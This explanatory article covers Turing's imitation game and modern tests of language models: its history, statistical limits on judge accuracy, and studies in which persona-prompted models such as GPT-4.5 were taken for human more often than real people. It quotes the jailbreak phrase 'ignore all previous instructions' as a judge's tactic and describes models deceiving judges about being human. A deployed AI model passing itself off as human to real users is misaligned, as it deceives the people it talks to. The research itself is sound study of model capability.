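# Judge-based imitation tests as measures of language model capability

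## The imitation test and what it was meant to show

An imitation test is a test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by what each says. The best-known form is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 under the name "imitation game". For decades it was mostly a topic for philosophers and a format for chatbot contests. Researchers now also use it to measure language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of human writing.

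### Turing's game

Turing first applied the idea to chess. In a 1948 report he imagined a weak chess player who receives moves from another room and has to work out whether they come from a second weak player or from a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a clerk carries out by hand. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) traces several elements of the later test to this report, including the human judge and the exclusion of irrelevant physical features. Chess did not impress Turing's critics because it follows fixed rules. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) recounts that some of them insisted no machine would ever master language. Turing's next version of the test used conversation instead of chess.

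Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

The game starts with three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must say at the end which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator get it wrong. If asked about the length of his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can make the same claim.

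All communication is typed, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends its text down a wire), so that voices don't give the players away. Turing wanted to separate a person's intellectual capacities from physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for failing to "shine in beauty competitions".

Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether the interrogator would now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. The measure is the interrogator's error rate, and the man–woman game provides the baseline. Suppose that interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40 games out of 100. A machine does as well as the man if they are also wrong in 40 out of 100 games with the machine. For this reason, the philosopher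 Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, treats the man–woman game as part of the scoring, while other readers have dismissed it as a distraction.

It is less clear whom the machine should imitate. Some commentators think Turing wanted it to pass for a woman. But later in his paper he gave the other player's part to "a man", and Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four different pairings of players in the text. Modern tests leave out sex, and the judge only has to decide which player is human.

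Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", which is still the usual term for the person or machine being judged. The interrogator is called the judge, and a game is one round of questioning that ends in a verdict. In a three-party test, the 1950 form, the judge questions one human and one machine together and must say which is the human. Judge accuracy is the share of games in which the verdict is right. The win rate is the share in which the judge picks the machine as the human, so an accuracy of 70% means a win rate of 30%. The chance level is 50%, the accuracy expected from a judge who guesses at random.

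### What success was supposed to count for

Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking without defining the term. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because it thinks differently from a human. A man pretending to be a machine would also lose, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Losing the game is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot think. Whether winning is good evidence that it can is a separate dispute ("Does successful imitation show capability?").

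In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721, but a machine that gave it instantly would have been recognized as a machine. The game measures resemblance to a person, so in this case a slow, wrong answer does better than an instant, correct one.

Scholars also disagree about whether Turing meant anyone to run the test. Gonçalves argues that it was a thought experiment, which Turing varied from page to page to suit his argument, and that readers who look for a laboratory protocol have misread him. There is good support for this in Turing's paper, where he set aside the suggestion of trying the game at once on existing computers because he was asking about "imaginable computers". Yet the same passage mentions using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics of correct identifications,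 which is close to what experimenters do today. Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment, though he did not work out how to make the measurement.

### What Turing fixed about the judge

Turing specified few details of the test. His 1950 paper mentions an "average interrogator" and "five minutes of questioning", but both phrases come from a single sentence that makes a prediction. The paper doesn't give a number of judges or games. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Turing did not require a time limit, so judges might in principle continue until they felt sure. He left the human witness almost as undefined, although the same entry notes that changing this person's age or linguistic ability can make the machine's task easier or harder.

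Turing said more about the judge in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, recorded on 10 January 1952. In the published text, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a jury replaces the single interrogator, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors into thinking it is human. Turing did not specify the proportion. He said the jurors "should not be expert about machines".

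The 1952 game is a two-party test in which a juror faces one witness and must say whether it is a human or a machine. A juror who fears the embarrassment of being fooled can answer "machine" every time, a problem the three-party form avoids. To address this, Turing proposed that each jury judge "quite a number of times" and that some of the witnesses be real men, so that a juror who always answers "machine" will sometimes be wrong.

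*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) observes that non-specialist judges make the test somewhat easier for the machine, which can look unfair. Gonçalves gives two reasons why Turing wanted them. Turing had written in 1948 that people are little tempted to see intelligence in a thing whose behaviour they can explain and predict, so he expected experts to explain a machine's performance away. He was also interested in a change in general opinion, which ordinary judges would register and specialists might miss. Both reasons make sense for an argument about how people will come to speak of machines, but they carry less weight if the aim is to find out how closely a machine resembles a person, because an inattentive judge then makes the machine look better than it is. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford similarly complained in 1995 that success in the game depends heavily on how clever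 and knowledgeable the judge is, which the rules don't specify.

### The 70% forecast

Turing wrote in the 1950 paper that he believed computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would, in about fifty years, play the game well enough that an average interrogator would correctly pick out the machine at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. The 70% figure is the most quoted number in the paper.

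Turing was making a prediction, but many later writers have turned it into a rule by which a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges. His sentence begins "I believe", and he followed it with a second belief, that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. He then defended publishing conjectures, provided that the writer marks them as such. He never wrote that a machine which reaches 30% can think, or that it has passed. The standard he proposed was the comparison with the man–woman game.

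Another argument against a 30% pass mark is that a machine can meet it even when the judge is right 70% of the time. Such a judge gets 20 more games right in every 100 than expected from guessing, and so can usually detect the machine.

In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, takes this much later date as a postponement of the earlier prediction. Turing may equally have been predicting something harder, with the year 2000 marking only partial success in a short conversation. The 70% figure would then be even less like a pass mark.

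Turing did not specify how to score the test, so people who run it have to choose a rule. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three in use: the 70% figure, doing better than chance at convincing the judge, and the comparison with the man–woman game. A machine with a 35% win rate passes under the first rule but fails under the second.

### ELIZA, Eugene Goostman and the 30% "pass"

ELIZA, a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, picks keywords out of a user's sentence and works them into a reply like a psychotherapist's. It has almost no knowledge of the world, yet it persuaded some people that they were talking to a person. Experimenters now use it as a deliberately weak witness to check that their judges can detect a machine at all.

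Weizenbaum described his experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test", and Gonçalves traces the later public contests to his influence. The best known was the Loebner Prize, which began in 1991. A program named PC Therapist won the first three rounds, and in the first, five of the ten judges mistook it for a human.

The contest that made the most news took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, by its organisers Warwick and Shah (2016), describes 150 five-minute games. Thirty judges each played five games, one against each of five programs, and every game also included a hidden human. The organisers wanted to know whether a machine could cause a wrong identification more than 30% of the time, the threshold they listed as Turing's criterion for a pass.

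One of the five programs was Eugene Goostman, which three programmers had begun in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It poses as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who writes English as a second language, so that a judge will forgive gaps in its knowledge and mistakes in its grammar. Of the 30 judges, 33% took it for a human, and Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. Some accounts still repeat this claim, including BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, which describes the event as the one "when a machine first passed the Turing test".

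Only ten of the 30 judges (33%) took the program for a human, so the announcement depended on a single judge more than the nine who would have made 30%. If 30% were the mark, PC Therapist had already passed in 1991 with 50%, and nobody thinks a program of that kind settled Turing's question.

The 33% is also not directly comparable with a chance level of 50%, because it is not a win rate in the sense defined above, where the judge must choose one of the two witnesses. On the Royal Society score sheet, judges could mark each witness as human, machine or "unsure". Warwick and Shah report that one judge marked both witnesses as human despite having been told that one was a machine.

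Opinions differ on whether it was fair for Goostman to pose as a boy from Odesa. Turing said in 1952 that the computer might use "all sorts of tricks", and Proudfoot thinks this covers posing as a foreigner, although she denies that Goostman passed. Gonçalves holds that Turing meant to exclude any machine built specially for the test, and cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so as to produce an intended result. Even the organisers thought it unlikely that any machine of the time would fool 30% of a jury of twelve computer scientists, and they thought machines were a long way from keeping up the pretence for half an hour.

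### Why researchers have come back to it

In recent three-party tests, some language models have done far better than Goostman ("How often ordinary judges are fooled in live conversation"). But the practical reason for the renewed interest in imitation tests is that the usual alternative has weaknesses. Most tests of language models are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Once such a set is public, its questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Even a secret set stops being useful when every good model answers nearly all of it correctly, because their scores are then too close to show which model is better.

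The judge in an imitation test is not limited to a fixed list of questions. When the other speakers in the 1952 discussion wanted to know what the judge might ask, Turing answered "Anything", and added that the questions need not really be questions. The judge can also follow up on the machine's answers. In a specimen dialogue from the 1950 paper, the interrogator takes the line in which Shakespeare compares someone to a summer's day and asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it would not scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that the Dickens character Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to it. Nobody could have written that last challenge in advance, because it depends on the machine's previous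 answer.

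## What it means for a judge to do no better than chance

When judges are right in only half of their games, they have done no better than guessing, and people often say that the machine they judged is indistinguishable from a person. This can mean that the machine's conversation does not differ from a person's, or only that these judges did not find the difference. Probability theory gives an exact way to distinguish the two meanings.

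### How far apart two sources are

A person or a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Statisticians therefore describe each by its distribution, which gives the probability that it will produce each possible text. If the model is exactly as likely as the person to produce any given text, their distributions are identical and even a perfect judge can only guess.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far two distributions differ. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each possible text, ignore the sign, add up all the differences and halve the total. If h(s) is the probability that the human source produces the text s, and m(s) is the same for the machine,

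TV = ½ × Σ |m(s) − h(s)|.

TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when neither source ever produces a text that the other could produce.

Suppose a judge sees one short message, and the two sources differ only in how often they make a typo. People make one in 30% of their messages and the machine in 10%. The two probabilities differ by 0.2 for messages with a typo (0.3 against 0.1) and by 0.2 for messages without one (0.7 against 0.9). TV is half the sum of these differences, or 0.2.

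The human distribution depends on which humans the experimenter chooses. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) notes that it can belong to one person or to a group. In an imitation test it belongs to the human witnesses, so a machine might match a pool of students and still differ from a pool of retired teachers.

Nobody can calculate TV for real language, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Sadasivan and colleagues made a rough estimate for GPT-2, an early language model, by sorting its vocabulary into five groups and comparing only the order in which the groups occurred. By this estimate, larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human web text at every text length tested. But two different sentences can have the same sequence of groups, so the estimate can be much lower than the true distance.

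### The best possible judge

TV limits how often any judge can be right. Take a judge who sees one text, which is equally likely to come from either source. Whatever the judge's method, it amounts to a set of texts that the judge calls "machine". Let M be the probability that a machine text falls in this set and H the probability that a human text does. The judge is right about a share M of the machine texts and a share 1 − H of the human texts, so

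accuracy = ½M + ½(1 − H) = ½ + ½(M − H).

The judge wants to make M − H as large as possible. The way to do this is to call a text "machine" whenever the machine is more likely than a person to produce it, and M − H then equals TV. The best possible accuracy is therefore

½ + TV/2.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive the same limit from Le Cam's lemma. The judge has two error rates, the share of human texts it calls "machine" and the share of machine texts it calls "human". By the lemma, their smallest possible sum is 1 − TV.

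In the typo example, the best judge says "human" when it sees a typo and "machine" otherwise. It correctly labels 30% of the human messages and 90% of the machine's, or 60% overall, which matches ½ + 0.2/2. It mislabels most of the human messages, but no other method has a higher overall accuracy.

In a three-party test the judge sees one text of each kind and has to say which is which. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that accuracy then cannot exceed

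½ + TV − TV²/2.

They stated the result for the area under the ROC curve, a standard score for automatic detectors. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that this area equals the share of correct choices when a judge sees one item of each kind side by side. The proof starts from the fact that, at any threshold, the share of machine texts a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most the total variation distance (TV).

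Accuracy reaches this upper limit only when every text either could have come from just one source or is equally likely to have come from both. Suppose that 20% of the machine's texts are ones that no person would write, 20% of the human texts are ones that the machine would never write, and both sources produce the rest equally often. TV is again 0.2. The judge has to guess only when both texts come from the shared part, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of games. The judge is right in half of those games and in all of the other 36%, so accuracy is 32% + 36% = 68%, which equals the limit.

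In the typo example, a second message doesn't improve the judge's accuracy. The judge is right in the 27% of games where only the person makes a typo and wrong in the 7% where only the machine does. In the other 66% the judge guesses and is right half the time, so total accuracy is 27% + 33% = 60%, the same as with one message. Seeing one text of each kind can never lower the best possible accuracy, because the judge can always ignore one of them.

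| TV | Best accuracy, one text | Upper limit, one text of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 59.5% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 99.5% |

### From single texts to conversations

A judge who reads more can detect smaller differences. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if two sources differ at all, the distance between collections of independent texts from each source grows towards 1 as the collections get larger. In the typo example, the best judge of a single message is right 60% of the time. With ten messages from one witness, the best rule is to say "human" if at least two contain typos, which is right about 79% of the time. With twenty messages, the best possible accuracy is about 88%.

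According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of texts needed to tell two sources apart is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between their text distributions. Halving that distance therefore requires about four times as many texts. Fewer are enough if one source sometimes produces text that the other never would.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that the texts are often not independent, since sentences in the same document tend to resemble each other. In an extreme version of the typo example, 30% of people make a typo in every message and the rest never make one, while the machine makes a typo in every message in 10% of its conversations and never makes one in the others. Later messages then give the judge no new information, so accuracy stays at 60% however long the conversation lasts. Real conversations fall between this extreme and full independence.

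In a live test, the judge's questions also influence what the witnesses write. The relevant distance is between whole conversations, including anything else the judge observes, such as the delay before each reply. This distance can vary between judges even when the witnesses are the same. A judge who asks only yes-or-no questions will see few typos from either witness, and the distance may be close to zero. A judge who asks a witness to add two large numbers, as Turing's interrogator did, may learn more from one answer than from an hour of small talk.

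The single-text formula still works for a two-party test if TV is measured over conversations with a fixed way of questioning. The formula for one text of each kind is only a guide to live three-party games because it assumes the two texts are independent, and a judge can make them dependent by repeating one witness's answer to the other.

### Why a judge's failure proves less than a judge's success

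If a judge is right in 80% of many two-party games with equal odds, the two sources must differ, with a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.6. This holds however the judge told them apart, and whether or not the judge can explain it. There must be enough games to rule out luck (see "How to read a result near chance").

An accuracy of 50% sets no limit on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. They may be identical, or they may differ completely in a way the judge overlooked. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out that a judge who uses only part of the available information may show that a model is poor but "cannot certify that it is good".

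If a model has learned a single good sentence and always repeats it, a person who reads one output at a time sees a normal sentence and can only guess whether a model wrote it. A judge who knew how often the model produces each sentence would detect it easily.

Their experiments showed a milder form of the same defect. One model, set to favour likely words, wrote headlines for news stories. Twenty crowdworkers rated how typical each headline was, for 100 headlines by people and 100 by the model. A simple classifier that used only the average ratings was wrong about the source 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. When it also used the probability the model gave each headline, its error rate fell to 13%. Judged by the ratings alone, the model would have seemed nearly indistinguishable from a person, although an accuracy of 87% on the same headlines implies a TV of at least 0.74.

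*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure of encoding, where the text contains no information about its source, from a failure of readout, where the information is there but the judge doesn't use it. Human judges saw pairs of answers to questions about short stories, with one answer written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-5. A simple statistical model that compared features such as typos and punctuation told the two apart with 92.5% accuracy. The human judges did much worse, so most of their errors were failures of readout.

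Judges can also average 50% when they detect a real difference but disagree about what it means. Suppose half of the judges in the typo example take typos as a sign of a person, while the other half take them as a sign of a broken program. The first group is right 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the average is 50%.

When a machine wins 50% of three-party games, the judges did no better on average than guessing, given the questions they chose and the time they had. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) calls such a machine "indistinguishable" from a human, which is too strong if it refers to the conversations themselves. The judges in that study detected the much weaker ELIZA, so they were not guessing in every game, but they may have missed subtler differences.

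TV can be nearly 1 even when no practical judge could succeed. Language models choose their words using pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. A limited number of seeds can produce only a limited number of outputs, and a person is extremely unlikely to write any of them word for word. In theory, a judge who could check a text against all of these outputs would almost always be right. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that no efficient method can exploit this if the number generator is good, so they define a second distance that counts only the differences a computer could find in a reasonable time. This is the more useful meaning of "indistinguishable" in practice, but it is still a much stricter standard than ordinary people failing to notice a difference within five minutes.

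### Sensitivity and bias

TV describes the sources. Psychologists describe a judge with signal detection theory, which separates the judge's bias towards one answer from the judge's ability to tell two things apart.

A judge's bias toward one answer matters most in two-party tests, where the judge questions a single witness. Turing proposed including real men among the witnesses, which exposes a juror who always answers "machine", but accuracy can still mislead when the bias is less extreme.

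In his teaching notes *Sensitivity and Bias*, Georgeson invents a case in which doctors and a computer look for tumours in X-rays. The doctors correctly classify 80% of the plates with tumours and 80% of those without. The computer correctly classifies 98% of the plates with tumours and 62% of those without. Both have an average accuracy of 80%. The computer is better at telling the two kinds of plate apart, but its accuracy is no higher because it answers "tumour" too readily.

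The measure that shows this is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime". The theory assumes that each witness leaves the judge with an impression of how human it seems. Impressions vary from game to game, both for people and for machines, and each set follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′. It is zero if the judge cannot tell people from machines at all. In a two-party test,

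d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is the share of human witnesses the judge calls human, and the false-alarm rate is the share of machines the judge calls human. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In Georgeson's example, d′ is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the computer.

In a three-party test the judge compares two impressions and picks the witness who seems more human. The difference between the impressions has an average of d′, but it varies more than either impression alone, by a factor of √2. This gives

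d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct).

In a three-party game, an accuracy of 50% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 0, and 76% corresponds to a d′ of about 1. In a two-party game, an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 would be right only 69% of the time. Accuracies from the two forms of the test are not directly comparable, because the same sensitivity produces a different percentage in each.

A judge in a three-party test cannot lean towards answering "human" or "machine", but may still favour the witness on the left. If the experimenter puts the human on each side equally often, this habit neither helps nor harms the machine on average, though it makes the judge look worse at telling human from machine than they are.

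Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is free of bias only if the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. The TV limits hold without this assumption.

### A machine that wins 73% of its games

Values of d′ can also be negative. In the study by Jones and Bergen, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a particular character, won 185 of its 254 five-minute games. That is a win rate of 73% and a judge accuracy of 27%. Since z(0.27) is about −0.61,

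d′ = √2 × (−0.61) ≈ −0.87.

Stanislaw and Todorov say a negative d′ usually comes from chance or from judges mixing up the answers, for example by pressing the wrong button. Chance is an unlikely explanation for 185 wins in 254 games, and the judges did not mix up the answers when the machine was ELIZA, which they identified correctly in most games. The remaining explanation is that they noticed a real difference and misread it. Jones and Bergen similarly suggest that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, which a machine may fit better than many real people. Language models can make the same kind of mistake when they act as judges. Zhao and colleagues found a d′ of −1.11 for GPT-4 when it had to pick the human's answer, because it took long answers to be human when most of them were its own.

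A judge who reversed every verdict in the GPT-4.5 games would have been right 73% of the time. The limit for one text of each kind shows how large TV must be for this to happen:

½ + TV − TV²/2 ≥ 0.73.

This is the same as (1 − TV)² ≤ 0.54, so 1 − TV is at most about 0.735 and TV is at least about 0.26. The true distance could be much larger, since a better judge might have been right more than 73% of the time. The figure is approximate because these were live conversations, but whatever its exact value, the judges' verdicts show that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the human witnesses.

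If the aim is to match people, a higher win rate is better for the machine only up to 50%. A win rate of 73% is as far from chance as one of 27%, so both indicate an equally large difference between the machine and people. The direction still matters a great deal if the concern is deception, because at 73% the judges usually took the machine for the human.

Jones and Bergen accept that a machine that wins too often has, in one sense, failed a test of indistinguishability. They answer that if two real people competed as witnesses, one might win most of the games because of their personality or way of writing, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. This is a good objection to treating every detectable difference as a sign of a machine. Even a program that imitated one particular person perfectly would differ from a varied pool of people, just as that person does. To find out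 whether a machine's style lies outside the human range, an experimenter would have to compare its win rate with those of individual people playing against the same pool.

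## How often ordinary judges are fooled in live conversation

Jones and Bergen's experiments, published in May 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, are the best evidence so far on how often people without special training mistake a language model for a human in a live three-party test. GPT-4.5 had a 73% win rate in these experiments. Earlier tests had very different results, and in some, judges identified the machine almost every time.

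### The main experiment

Jones and Bergen first ran the games with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who took part for course credit and were 21 years old on average. They then repeated the games with 158 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to see whether the results would hold in a different population. The Prolific workers had an average age of 39.

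Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge questioned another participant and a machine at the same time, using two chat windows on a split screen. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. Messages had a limit of 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that their speed would not identify it. After five minutes at most, the judge had to decide which witness was human, rate their own confidence and give a reason. Judges got no feedback between rounds.

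The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median conversation had 8 messages and took 4.2 minutes, so a typical judge compared about four short replies from one witness with about four from the other.

Jones and Bergen preregistered the study, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. This prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one they like best. Their main prediction was that judges would be unable to tell people from two language models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, when each model had a persona prompt, an instruction telling it which human character to play and how that character writes. The character was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The prompt also supplied recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the pay for the study or the psychology courses offered that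 term.

The table gives the win rates, including those from a later study with longer games.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% (89 of 150) |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) |
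| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) |

In the five-minute games, both the students and the online workers picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the real person. Llama did about as well as the human witnesses with the students and better with the online workers. The students were harder to fool in general ("What makes a judge skilled"), and both models did much worse without the persona prompt ("How much effort goes into making the model imitate").

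ELIZA won 23% of its five-minute games overall, which is a lot for a program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen found that many judges chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These judges expected an AI to be polite, as modern chatbots are. Some judges may also have been careless.

### Fifteen-minute games

Five minutes may be too short to expose a good imitation, so Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered study with a 15-minute limit. They recruited 205 new people through Prolific and analysed 396 games. Judges could not finish early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

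In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both the model and the time limit changed between GPT-4.5's 76% and GPT-5's 59%, so that gap doesn't isolate the effect of the extra time. Llama and ELIZA give a better comparison because both faced online workers under both time limits. With more time, Llama's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as either about one time in ten, so neither is strong evidence, but both are consistent with more time helping judges a little. Even with 15 minutes, judges chose Llama over the person in more than half of its games, and they were no more accurate in the 15-minute games where people exchanged more messages.

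### What the judges asked and why they decided as they did

Turing's sample questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess. The judges in the five-minute games mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about such things as the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. They tested the witness's awareness of its situation, for example by asking about the weather or the layout of the chat window, in 13% of games. Questions that tested knowledge or reasoning came up in only 12%. (A game could fall into several categories.)

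Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its role. Few judges tried either. Asking about the weather or about human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models imitate talk about human experience easily because their training data contain so much of it. They also warn that the judges who sent strange messages may have already been more skilled, so the messages themselves may not explain the better results.

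The reasons judges gave were also mostly about manner. The largest group, 27%, concerned linguistic style, such as a typo. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness repeatedly avoiding questions. Many judges could give only a gut feeling. Judges were most often right when they cited how directly a witness handled questions or something the witness did not know. Ignorance is a good sign that a witness is human because a language model has to pretend not to know things. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing what they knew.

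A 50% win rate in these games is mainly evidence about casual conversation. In most games nobody gave the machine a hard problem, so we learn little from its success about whether it could have solved one.

### Earlier two-party tests

A two-party test is easier to run because each game needs only one witness, and many of the first experiments with modern language models took this form. By far the largest was an online game from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in its first month, in over 10 million conversations. Players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. They had 20 seconds and 100 characters for each message, so each side usually sent only four or five.

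The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and each had a character with a name, a job and a way of writing. Some made spelling mistakes, and some left the chat as if offended. Players guessed correctly in 68% of games: 73% of those with a person and 60% of those with a bot. In the about 26,000 chats with a comment about spelling, players recognised the bot only 54.7% of the time. Jannai and colleagues suspect that these players saw a mistake and concluded that a person had made it.

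The game was a poor experiment in some ways. Nobody had a fixed role as judge or witness, and some players pretended to be bots for fun, which made real people harder to recognise. People could also play as often as they liked.

More controlled tests followed. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its most successful prompt, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a test with 500 people recruited on Prolific, each of whom played one five-minute game. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. The published version of that paper (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added a repeat with undergraduates, who called GPT-4o human 77% of the time and real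 people 71%.

The 54% for GPT-4 looks like guessing, but the judges were not guessing. They called real people human clearly more often than they called GPT-4 human, which they could not have done if the two had seemed the same to them. The sensitivity formula for two-party tests shows how well they separated them:

d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.54) ≈ 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34.

With a d′ of 0.34, the same judges would have been right in about 59% of games if they had seen GPT-4 and a person side by side. The next table repeats the calculation for the other tests. The calculation assumes the bell-shaped curves of signal detection theory and treats all the judges in a test as one judge, so the last column is only a rough guide.

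| Two-party test | Judges called the machine human | Judges called people human | d′ | Equivalent three-party accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?" bots | 40% | 73% | 0.87 | 73% |
| GPT-4, 2023 test | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 | 62% |
| GPT-4, 2024 test | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 59% |
| GPT-4o, students | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | 45% |
| ELIZA, 2024 test | 22% | 67% | 1.21 | 80% |

The method can be checked against results for ELIZA, which was also tested in real three-party games. The calculation puts judges' accuracy at 80%, and they were right in 77% of the five-minute games and 83% of the 15-minute ones.

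### Why the three-party test is stricter

Jones and Bergen give two reasons why the three-party form should be harder for a machine. The judge can compare the machine directly with a real person, while a judge with one witness has to rely on an idea of what people are like. The judge also knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine, so even a trusting judge has to reject one of them.

A machine therefore cannot reach 50% just by seeming plausible. It has to look at least as human as the person in the other window in half of its games, so its score depends on how hard that person tries. A bored participant who types one-word answers is easy to beat. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human witnesses would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also received instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

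Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tried to measure the difference by using the same model in both forms. They prompted Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to behave like a person. In a two-minute chat with one witness, 18 of 41 judges (44%) recognised it as a machine. In a five-minute test with two witnesses, 22 of 31 (71%) recognised it.

The direction of this result is believable, but the size of the change cannot be attributed to the second witness, because the longer test also gave judges more time, used a quiz to remove inattentive people, and paid a bonus for a correct answer. The shorter test had no human witnesses, so its 44% may reflect the judges' bias as much as their ability.

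### Three-party tests of older models

In three-party tests of older language models, judges nearly always identified the machine. Rahimov and colleagues report that Restrepo Echavarría ran ten sessions of about seven minutes over WhatsApp, and judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them.

The most careful of these studies, *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), followed Turing's 1950 text closely. Participants came to the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each witness, and gave a verdict by putting a sticky note marked "human" or "computer" on each. There was no time limit. The researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments, following Turing's remark that jurors should not be experts about machines.

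In Turing's man–woman game, run for comparison, judges identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is close to guessing. GPT-4-Turbo failed by Turing's own standard, because all but one of the 37 judges (97%) identified the machine when it played against a person.

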